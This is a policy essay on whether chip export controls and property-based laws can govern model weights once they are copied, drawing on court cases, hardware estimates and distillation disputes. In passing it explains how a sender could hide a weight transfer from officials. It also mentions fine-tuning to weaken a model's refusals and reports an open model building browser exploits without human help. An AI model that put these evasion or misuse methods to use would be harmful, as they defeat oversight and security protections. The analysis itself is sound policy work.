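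### Three bills on sales, tracking and production

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress was close to passing it and two other measures as part of the annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the July move to combine them. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

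The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The government currently has discretion over such sales, and its policy has changed. In early 2026, it began licensing sales of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers despite Democratic senators' objections, which Newsday reported. The H200 was equally tangible before and after that decision, so whether Chinese companies could buy it depended on what officials in Washington wanted.

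The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Companies would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. Of the three bills, only the Chip Security Act depends on tracking individual objects after they are sold. The MATCH Act is meant to preserve the concentration of supply, which would make little sense if being tangible were enough to keep chips under control.

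### Chips that Washington does not control

China's own production is the clearest threat to that concentration. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Huawei may not meet that target, and its Ascend chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. But when a Chinese company designs, makes and sells a chip in China, American officials cannot withhold the chip itself and can only try to withhold the machines and components used to make it.

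Front companies have exploited this part of the supply chain as well. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for intermediaries that passed them to Huawei. The main advantage of concentrated manufacturing is that a single company can refuse such an order, but TSMC did not know who the real customer was.

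Chinese manufacturers also make advanced chips without EUV machines by using older equipment to print each layer in several steps. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that this was possible but less efficient. ASML's monopoly therefore slows Chinese production but doesn't stop it.

Export controls may speed up China's development of its own chips, which would make the controls ineffective. Chinese companies that cannot rely on buying Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy Huawei's, and those sales pay for Huawei's next generation. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, and Faisal reports that it has stopped selling the H200s for which it had licenses. Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, and that China's shortage of advanced manufacturing equipment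 limits output more than a shortage of customers does. Both arguments could be right, and which matters more will depend heavily on how long ASML keeps its lead in lithography.

### What imperfect control can achieve

Defenders of chip controls reply to the smuggling cases that even controls that let some chips through make AI more expensive and slower to develop for those they target. This reply is stronger because nobody can copy a chip, so each additional smuggled chip costs more money and adds to the risk of arrest.

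Prices give some idea of the effect. In its 2025 report on smuggling, the *Financial Times* found Nvidia B200 servers selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. At that premium, the money that would buy 20,000 chips in the United States buys about 13,300 in China, and the training run that takes 20,000 chips 58 days would take 87 days. Buyers of smuggled chips also get no warranty and may struggle to get repairs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

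A month's delay on one training run is modest, though the effect is larger for a developer that cannot get enough chips at any price. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a developer can make up for some of the missing hardware. The delay's value depends on the policy's purpose. Each month added to a rival's schedule helps a government that wants its own companies to stay a year ahead. The delay is much less useful for preventing anyone from training a particularly dangerous model, because a run that takes 87 days instead of 58 still produces the weights.

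## Which legal powers stop working when a file is copied instead of shipped?

A developer can send a trained model's weights abroad as a file, without anything passing through a port. Many statutes give officials, prosecutors or owners power over an "article", "goods" or a "copy". Lawmakers chose these words when valuable things mostly traveled as objects, and courts have since had to decide whether they cover transmitted files. The answers vary by statute, partly because the words apply to different stages of the copying.

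### How a file gets from one machine to another

To send a file, a computer reads the bits from its drive into working memory and divides them into packets, usually of about 1,500 bytes each. A terabyte fills nearly 700 million packets. A network card turns each packet into pulses of light or electricity. Routers hold the packet for a moment, read its address and send out fresh pulses. The receiving computer puts the packets in order, requests any missing ones again, and records the bits by changing the state of its own drive.

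The weights then exist in two physical copies, the sender's and a new one on a drive that was already at the destination. "Moving" a file between computers means copying it and then deleting the original.

A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry one terabyte in about 13 minutes, so the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 75 minutes. A courier with a drive would need most of a day to cross the Pacific and would have to clear customs on arrival.

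A law about objects could apply to the sender's drive or to the new copy on the recipient's drive. It is much harder to apply to what passed between them, because that was only signals.

### Articles at the border

Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, act against imported "articles" that infringe a US patent. The Commission can have customs officers keep the articles out, or it can order a company to stop importing and selling them.

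ClearCorrect, a Texas company, made clear plastic aligners for straightening teeth. It scanned models of patients' teeth and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan, which designed digital models of the teeth in each position they would move through and uploaded them to a server in Texas. ClearCorrect then 3D-printed the models and molded the aligners over them. Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign, complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission that this infringed its patents. Since no physical object had come from Pakistan, the Commission could act only if the digital models were "articles". In 2014 it decided that they were, and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them.

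A federal appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one in *ClearCorrect v ITC* (2015). Chief Judge Prost held that "articles" means material things. Dictionaries from the period mostly defined the word that way, and Congress had used it interchangeably with "goods" and "merchandise". The rest of section 337 was also written for physical objects. For example, the Treasury must notify all ports of entry when someone tries to import articles subject to a seizure order, which can help officers find a crate of aligners but not a data transmission, since nobody presents one at a port. Prost also criticized the Commission for quoting a 1922 Senate report on the law's breadth while omitting the words that tied the law to the importation of goods.

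Judge O'Malley agreed with the result, and thought that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted a trade agency to regulate the internet. Judge Newman dissented. She thought that Congress had written the law broadly to reach new kinds of unfair competition, and that digital products had become an ordinary part of trade. Customs officials had treated software sent over the internet as imported merchandise. She added that the Commission could enforce its orders against companies even where nobody could stop a transmission at a port.

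Newman's last point weakens the argument from ports of entry. The Commission's order bound ClearCorrect and did not ask customs to stop anything. A company that disobeys such an order risks a penalty of up to the greater of $100,000 a day or twice the value of the imports. The evidence about what "articles" meant in 1930 is harder to answer, and it would probably have been enough on its own.

After this ruling, a company that infringed a US patent while training a model abroad might have drives containing the model's weights stopped at the border, while its American customers freely downloaded the same weights. But the court was deciding what power Congress had given one agency in 1930. It did not suggest that Congress lacked the power to regulate imported data, so the case gives little support to the power claim, the idea that the state's legal power over AI depends on a tangible object.

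### What Sergey Aleynikov took, and what he made

Sergey Aleynikov wrote high-frequency trading software for the bank Goldman Sachs. In June 2009, on his last day before leaving for a start-up that planned to compete with Goldman, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's source code to a server in Germany. He later downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and took some of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. A federal jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to just over eight years in prison.

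One charge was under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to carry or transmit stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" across state lines or abroad. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that the code was not a good when Aleynikov took it. He had not taken physical control of anything, and Goldman still had its code. The flash drive did not help the prosecution, because storing intangible property on an object after a theft does not make it a stolen good. Congress had added the word "transmits" to the Act in 1988, but the court read this as aimed at electronic transfers of money, which the Act lists separately from goods.

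The second charge, theft of a trade secret, also failed. The statute at the time required the secret to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman had never meant to sell its trading system. Judge Calabresi agreed with the ruling but said he hoped Congress would return to the subject. Within the year, Congress passed the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012, which extended the offense to products and services that a company uses in commerce, even if it doesn't sell them, but did not change the word "goods" in the stolen property statute.

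New York State then prosecuted Aleynikov for the same upload under a 1967 law. The law prohibits making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material, including by electronic means, without any right to do so and with intent to appropriate its use. The defense argued that nobody can touch source code. New York's highest court upheld the conviction in 2018. It reasoned that an idea begins as something intangible but the medium that stores it is generally physical, and that the jury had heard that the code took up space on the German server's drive.

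The two rulings can be reconciled because the federal statute applied to what Aleynikov took, which was not a physical object, while the state law applied to the copy he made, which was physical because it was recorded on a drive. Louisiana's supreme court had used much the same reasoning when it let New Orleans tax software delivered by telephone line.

An employee in New York who uploaded a laboratory's secret weights would make a tangible reproduction in the same way, wherever the server was. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the weights are "secret scientific material", which seems likely for a closed model and impossible for one whose weights anyone can download. Unusually for a law that requires something tangible, this one fits copying better than taking. A contractor who walked out with the laboratory's only drive would have reproduced nothing, and would face an ordinary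 theft charge instead.

### Selling a copy without keeping one

People who own a book can sell it without asking the author. American copyright law gives this right to the owner of "a particular copy" or, for sound recordings, a particular "phonorecord". The statute defines both as material objects. ReDigi, a start-up, tried to use this right to build a market in second-hand music files. Its software sent a song to ReDigi's server in small packets and deleted each one from the seller's computer as it went, so two complete copies never existed at the same time. ReDigi compared the song to a train leaving one station and arriving at another.

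The appeals court in *Capitol Records v ReDigi* (2018) rejected the comparison. The seller had owned a recording on one device, and ReDigi had made a new recording on another. That is reproduction, which only the copyright owner may authorize, and deleting the old recording does not undo it. Judge Leval also noted that a seller could keep duplicates on devices that ReDigi's software did not check. Owners could still sell the device that held the music.

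Selling the drive that holds the file is awkward for someone with a thousand songs on a home computer but quite practical for model weights, since a terabyte drive is cheap to post. A company that had bought a copy of a model on a drive could sell the drive, assuming that copyright protects weights at all and that the developer had sold the copy instead of licensing it. It could not lawfully send the weights over a network without the developer's agreement, even if it erased its own file.

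The Court of Justice of the European Union had reached the opposite result for software in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). Most of Oracle's customers downloaded its database software and paid once for a license with no time limit. UsedSoft bought licenses that customers no longer needed and resold them. Under EU law on computer programs, the copyright owner loses control over the resale of "a copy" after its first sale. Oracle argued that it had only licensed its software, never sold it. The court held that supplying a copy with a permanent license amounts to a sale, whether the copy comes on a disc or over the internet, because the customer gets the same thing for the same money. The new buyer could also download a fresh copy from Oracle's website.

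The seller has to make its own copy unusable. The court admitted that Oracle might find this hard to check, but said that sellers of software on discs had the same problem and could use technical protection such as product keys. This is a fair answer for a database that stops working without a valid key. But a file of weights has no built-in key check, so anyone who has software for running models can use a duplicate.

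*UsedSoft* also covers only computer programs. In 2019 the same court held that general EU copyright rules do not allow people to resell downloaded e-books, because their drafters meant the resale right for tangible objects. A European company's right to resell downloaded weights would depend on whether a court saw them as a program or another kind of work.

The EU's Court of Justice has defined "goods" more broadly than the US court did in Aleynikov's federal case. An English company, Software Incubator, acted as a sales agent for the software firm Computer Associates until the firm ended the contract. EU rules entitle agents to compensation if they arrange the "sale of goods", and the High Court awarded Software Incubator £475,000. The Court of Appeal in London reversed most of the award because goods had to be tangible and customers had received the software electronically. The UK Supreme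 Court then referred the question to the EU court, which ruled in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021) that goods are products that have a monetary value and can be traded, including software downloaded with a permanent license. The purpose of the rules helps explain the result, since an agent does the same work to find a customer whether the software arrives on a disc or by download.

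### The weights of Stable Diffusion

None of these cases concerned an AI model, but one brought by Getty Images, which licenses photographs, did. Getty sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, mainly for training the model on Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped that claim near the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and was left with a claim about imports.

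UK copyright law bars anyone from importing or distributing, in the course of business, an "article" that they know or have reason to believe is an "infringing copy" of a work. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion were such an article.

Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object and that its weights had reached the UK over the internet. It pointed to other statutes that use the word for physical things, and argued that nobody can import or possess information. On possession, it relied on *Your Response v Datateam*, in which a data manager failed to get a lien over a publisher's database.

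In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. The meaning of "article" depends on context, she said, since people speak of articles of clothing but also of newspaper articles and articles of faith. Here the context was an Act that defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". If an electronic copy can infringe, it would be odd for owners to lose their protection as soon as someone deals with that copy electronically. Parliament had only tapes and floppy disks in mind in 1988, but English courts generally read a statute in the light of later technology. *Your Response* concerned the common law of liens and did not settle what "possession" means in the copyright statute.

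She also drew on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held part of a copyright work for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case treated the chip as an infringing copy while it held the data. Nobody disputed that a chip was an article, so the case did not decide whether an article could be intangible.

Smith was wrong to describe copies in the cloud as having "no physical instantiation", because cloud storage consists of drives in data centers. Her conclusion can still hold, since the purpose of the Act does not depend on that claim. No object crosses the border in a download. If Stability had posted a drive to a customer in Leeds, its lawyers would have had to concede that the drive was an imported article. When the customer downloads the weights instead, they are stored on a drive that was already in Leeds. Smith could therefore find an import only by treating the weights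 themselves as the article.

Smith then found that downloads of Stable Diffusion to UK computers were imports. One of Stability's witnesses had accepted in cross-examination that there would have been many, and Smith thought the number might run into millions. An American court and an English court had thus reached opposite conclusions about the same word in two import laws. Much of the difference comes from the surrounding text, since Section 337 refers to ports of entry and the British Act refers to electronic storage.

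The finding did not cover people who used the model through DreamStudio, Stability's website. The servers were outside the UK and users received only pictures, so Getty accepted that no copy of the weights had entered the country.

### Why an article was not enough

Getty still had to show that the weights were an infringing copy. It argued that, under the Act, this depended only on how an article was made, and that making the weights had involved copying its photographs. Stability had stored the photographs on Amazon's cloud servers before training, and the chips had held temporary copies in memory during training. Getty did not claim that the weights themselves contained the photographs.

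Stability answered that an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy, and Smith agreed. She relied on unchallenged evidence from one of the experts, Professor Brox, about what the file contains. The weights of an early version of the model fill 3.44 gigabytes, while the training dataset came to about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much, so the file could not hold all the images. During training, each image changes the weights slightly, in competition with the others in its batch, and the weights end up recording patterns that many images share. Smith distinguished the memory chip in *Sony v Ball*, which had briefly contained a copy, from Stable Diffusion's weights, which in her view never had and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

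Getty objected that companies could then copy works abroad, where British law does not apply, and bring the results into the country. Smith did not deny this, but held that Parliament could not have meant the law to cover a model that is not itself a copy. The outcome therefore depended on what the weights contained, and Getty would have lost even if every customer had received Stable Diffusion on a physical drive.

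The ruling leaves open what would follow if a model had memorized a claimant's images. The experts on both sides agreed that models like Stable Diffusion can memorize individual training images and reproduce them almost exactly, probably because the same image appears many times in the data. But Getty had no evidence that this had happened to any of its works, so Smith did not have to decide the question.

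A German court has since dealt with that situation. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich regional court held that Suno's model contained copies of the songs, because people could extract them from it. The court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which discards some detail but still stores the work.

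The Freelance calls this a direct contradiction of the English ruling. The reasoning does differ, but so did the evidence. Under Smith's approach, a model that had memorized a photograph might well store a copy of it, and downloading that model in the UK could then be an unlawful import. The size comparison would be no defense, because 3.44 gigabytes can easily hold a few thousand pictures, even though it cannot hold 220 terabytes of them.

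Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a point "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" and said no court had considered it for an AI model. She also accepted that the point could have far-reaching effects on software and other intangible articles. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

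A win for Getty would mean that weights can infringe because of how a developer made them, even if they store no one's work. Companies that knowingly distribute such weights in the UK could be liable no matter where the model was trained. Photographers and publishers would have the power to stop them, and could use it to demand license fees or block a release. Neither the government nor the model's developer would gain any power over leaked weights.

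### New words for old statutes

Most of these gaps come from the wording of particular laws, and legislatures have closed some of them quickly. Congress took ten months to fix the trade secret statute after the court freed Aleynikov. Germany's parliament had acted about as fast on the theft of electricity. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gave consumers remedies for faulty digital content, so they no longer had to argue that a download was goods. American export rules apply to electronic transfers of technology as well as to shipments.

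Congress could overturn *ClearCorrect* just as easily by adding digital data to section 337, but that would make O'Malley's concern a practical one, because the Commission would gain authority over films, medical scans and any other file sent to the United States in breach of a patent or copyright. A law limited to model weights would avoid this, though its drafters would have to define when altered weights still count as the same model. They would also have to choose between regulating the copy and the act of copying. New York's law on scientific secrets covers the act of making a reproduction, so it can apply even when nothing crosses a border.

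Better drafting would help customs officers less. A container ship carries a list of its cargo, and officers can open a suspicious crate. A transmission has no such list, and the sender can encrypt the weights so that the packets look like any other encrypted traffic. The sender can also spread out the transfer. At 10 megabits per second, which many home connections can reach, a terabyte takes a little over nine days to send. The sender could route parts of it through several countries, or use a server that a foreign customer already rents inside the United States, so that the data crosses the border as that customer's ordinary traffic.

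An officer who did intercept the packets would hold one more encrypted copy. Blocking them would only make the sender try again.

In the court cases, the evidence of copying came from the parties at either end of the transfer. Goldman found Aleynikov's uploads in its network records. Align knew that its competitor ClearCorrect was designing aligners in Pakistan, and Getty learned about the downloads from Stability's witness and a public website. A law on imported weights could rely on similar evidence against a company that trades openly. It would rarely catch someone who copied the weights secretly, unless the developer noticed the traffic leaving its network.

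## Can control of chips stop copied weights from being used?

The strongest argument for the reach claim, the idea that control of chips extends to weights, is that a copied weights file does nothing until someone runs it. Running a large model takes AI chips, and a contractor who secretly copies a laboratory's one-terabyte model usually doesn't have them. Nobody can undo the copying, but a few companies make nearly all of the good chips. A government that decides who gets those chips would therefore decide who can use the weights, whether or not the law counts weights as property.

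Control of chips can stop only those uses of copied weights that need more chips than the holder of the copy can get. Running the model for a few people, offering it to millions, and training a better one need very different numbers of chips.

### Running one copy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read weights from memory. Drives are much too slow for this, so operators normally load the whole model into the chips' own memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,128. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for working memory, including a record of the conversations in progress.

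Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the file and the number of chips. For a model with one trillion parameters, before working memory:

| Bits per parameter | Size | H200s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 15 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 |
| 2 | 250 GB | 2 |

Rounding makes a model less accurate, and the loss is usually serious at 2 bits. At 4 bits, developers can avoid much of the loss by training the model with the rounding already in place. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which documents the 2.8-trillion-parameter model the company released in July 2026, describes this approach. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run. K3's hardware needs are therefore a good guide to those of K3.1 Pro.

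At 4 bits per parameter, either model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Ten H200s could just hold it, leaving almost no working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of a popular program for running models, states that K3 barely fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. It needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. K3 can also run on eight of AMD's MI355X chips, and vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide, links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Controlling Nvidia's sales alone would therefore not be enough to stop copied weights from being used.

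A B300 server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which most individuals can't afford but a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can. A single server is also a tiny order compared with those in the smuggling cases, in which prosecutors describe hundreds of servers.

People who can wait longer for an answer need less hardware. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, or about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. A home computer could store the model on a drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second and load the weights needed for each token in roughly seven seconds. K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a hard question might take 20,000 tokens, or about 41 hours. The same response would take less than three minutes on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the setup vLLM used for its tests.

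A rule limited to data center chips would not cover clusters of desktop computers, which may also be able to run a large model such as Kimi K3. In *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user estimates that K3 needs about 21 of Nvidia's older H100s, but recommends a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks as better value. The Spark is a desktop computer that Nvidia launched in 2025 at about $4,000, so 16 would cost about $64,000 at that price. The recommendation is not a measured result, but it is plausible on memory, since 16 machines with 128 gigabytes each have about 2 terabytes.

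### Serving millions of people

Operators can process far more tokens per chip by handling many requests at once. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, reports 2,633 tokens per second per chip with K3. If 10 million people each used 50,000 tokens a day, including the documents they submit and the model's reasoning, they would use 500 billion tokens a day in total. A chip running at LMSYS's rate all day would process about 227 million, so the service would need about 2,200 chips, and more to handle busy hours.

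Hardware control is much more promising at this scale. An operator with 2,200 chips needs a data center, a large power supply and a supplier who will ask who the customer is. A US rule on rented chips sets a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip capacity in US export rules), or about 760 H200s. The operator's chips are far above that threshold, while a single server is far below it. A service with millions of users also has to advertise, take payments and follow app store rules, so officials could often find it without counting chips.

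The same limit applies to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and use many more tokens than a person asking questions. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but each agent running at the same time needs its own share of the hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate that at most nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, if they ran on cheap models.

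### Training a successor

Training takes much more arithmetic than answering questions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Miraflow, an AI company's blog. If K3 used about twice as many, say 30 trillion, its main training run took 6 × 104 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. At 10^15 operations per second for each chip, 5,000 chips would need 43 days. The run would be about a fifth of the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

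The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, because developers also test ideas that fail. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. That spending was $433 million in all of 2023. A group that stole Anthropic's weights would benefit from its past spending but would need comparable hardware to keep up with its next models.

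However, copied weights do give a developer a head start. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro without repeating K3's main training run, and the new model scored about 11 points higher on a combined index, up from 44 to 55, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* [Kimi's biggest myth is that it wants everything, but its chips are limited] (2026). Anyone who downloads K3 can start from the same place, although matching Moonshot's result would still take a lot of compute.

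Smaller changes need far less computing power. LMSYS, a group outside Moonshot, adapted the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 in a 12-hour run that trained a small set of additional weights and left the original ones unchanged. K3's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school students, rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. The first score is surprisingly low for such a strong model, which suggests that the test conditions held it back, so the result is poor evidence of how much K3 improved. A reporting rule for very large training runs would not catch a run this small, and someone could use the same technique to weaken a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

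### Smaller models and the gap behind closed ones

These hardware figures describe 2026 models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer parameters, so the chips needed for a given use also change.

In data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 at the time. In July 2025, for example, the Korean company LG released a model with 32 billion parameters that scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent the previous December. At 4 bits per parameter, the LG model takes up about 16 gigabytes, half of the RTX 5090's memory. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize for particular benchmarks, so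 the lag in practical ability may be longer.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a more recent open model with 375 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as K3. It finds the model competitive with some closed models at multi-step tasks that involve using tools, but weaker at browsing the web. Two H200s could hold the model's weights at 4 bits each, which is more hardware than a gaming card but much less than K3 needs.

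The price of reaching a given benchmark score also fell by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. Part of the fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware, so the number of chips needed probably falls more slowly than the price. Even so, a threshold set as a number of chips will cover a shrinking share of dangerous capability unless officials keep lowering it, and lowering it extends the rules to more users who pose no danger.

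Open-weight models also follow closely behind closed ones, though the gap depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score and the day the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

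Other measures give a longer delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. K3.1 Pro nearly matched the best closed model on one test of computer tasks but scored less than half as much on another, in which models must rebuild whole programs.

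On these figures, someone who steals the best closed model on the market gains perhaps two to ten months over someone who waits and downloads an open one. The lead could be greater for an unreleased model. The figures also mean that, to prevent a particular use of AI, chip control has to work against people who obtained their weights lawfully. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have removed the models people had already downloaded.

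### Learning from a model's answers

A developer can also acquire much of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model (the "teacher"), records the answers, and trains another model (the "student") to produce similar answers. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller than the teacher.

In Epoch's data on small models, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family and size on answers from its much larger R1, and in January 2025 that model scored 62 percent while needing no more memory than the Alibaba model.

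DeepSeek owned the teacher model in that case, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Miraflow reports that Moonshot allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts and held millions of conversations. The alleged distillation did not involve copying a weights file, and Anthropic complained that it broke the company's terms of service, which is a contract claim.

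Training a student model on a teacher's answers takes little computing power. One million conversations of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on them takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, which one chip could perform in four and a half days. Generating the teacher's answers also takes computing power, but the teacher runs on its owner's chips. An American company's data center would therefore do part of the work for a competitor that cannot buy the same hardware.

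Distillation has limits. A student model learns only from the answers it sees, and many companies hide their models' full reasoning from customers. The student's developer also needs a good model to start from. But chip rules do little to prevent distillation unless they make it hard to train the student at all. A company that wants to prevent it has to check who its customers are and watch for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions.

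### Protecting the weights before anyone copies them

While the developer has the only copies of the weights, they are in the same place as the chips, so physical control of the servers helps to control the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule, since rescinded, would have allowed the weights of the most advanced American models to leave the country only if the recipient stored them under strict security conditions. The bureau pointed out that model designs and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, which makes the weights the part worth stealing.

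Locked rooms, guards and cameras make it harder to remove a drive or attach equipment to a server. Some recent AI chips can also keep weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip. The developer releases the key only to machines verified to be running approved software, so as long as the key stays secret, a thief can't use a copy of the encrypted file on hardware the developer hasn't approved. This is the closest that controlling chips comes to controlling the weights, but it depends on a secret key, which is itself a number that people could copy.

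Physical protection does not stop copying by employees who are allowed to use the weights, or by hackers who take over an employee's account. Sergey Aleynikov took Goldman Sachs's code over a network without removing any hardware. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. Their recommendations included keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are a large file, the limit makes copying them take longer and gives the company more time to notice.

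None of these measures helps with an open-weight model, because its developer can reduce the danger only before releasing it. Moonshot removed computer security data from K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model could still do most of what worried the company.

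### When one copy is enough

Supporters of hardware control can accept all this and still argue that chips limit how much harm a copy can do. If a criminal group can afford only one server, it can run only so many scams or search only so much software for weaknesses. This argument is reasonable for harms that grow with the amount of computing, but much less reassuring for harms that someone has to cause only once.

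Epoch AI tested one such case. Some users do not receive a security fix until days or weeks after a software company publishes it, and attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running in an isolated environment, built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A malicious website could have used these attacks to read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome, but thought that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

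If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $1,000 pays for an eight-chip server for about 42 hours. At that rate, an attacker with one server could build an attack of this kind roughly every two days, while an attacker with 1,000 chips could work on 125 at once. The number of chips therefore greatly affects how many attacks someone can build. But a finished attack is a file that its maker can copy and use against any number of people without AI chips, so limits on the hardware that runs the model do not restrict the use of attacks it has already produced.

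Defenders usually have more computing power than attackers, and they can use the closed models, which by Barry's estimate were as good as GLM 5.3 at this kind of work six or seven months earlier. In this case, though, the defenders had already found and fixed the weakness. They needed a faster way to get the fix to users, which has nothing to do with who owns AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues accept that some small-scale uses of compute, such as specialized military AI, may pose major risks, and that governments will probably need other approaches for them. Their own approach would leave out small-scale hardware, so it is not designed to stop someone from running copied weights on one server.

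### Which uses chip control reaches

For an openly released or stolen copy of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the answer depends on how much hardware the use requires:

| Use | Approximate hardware | What control of chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running it for a few people | 8 B300s or 16 B200s | Raise the cost, but rarely prevent it |
| Serving 10 million people | 2,200 chips or more | Prevent or limit it, if officials know who holds large clusters |
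| Training a comparable model from scratch | 5,000 chips for about six weeks | Delay it, and prevent it for most groups |

Chip controls affect a state differently than a private group. Bogaart and colleagues report that China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and the United States 72 percent. China's share is far more than anyone needs to run a copied model, and new export rules would not remove the chips already there. The rules can still affect how many people Chinese companies serve and how quickly they train their next models, because serving and training compete for the same chips. Huxiu describes Moonshot facing this tradeoff as it tries to earn more from customers while planning a larger flagship model.

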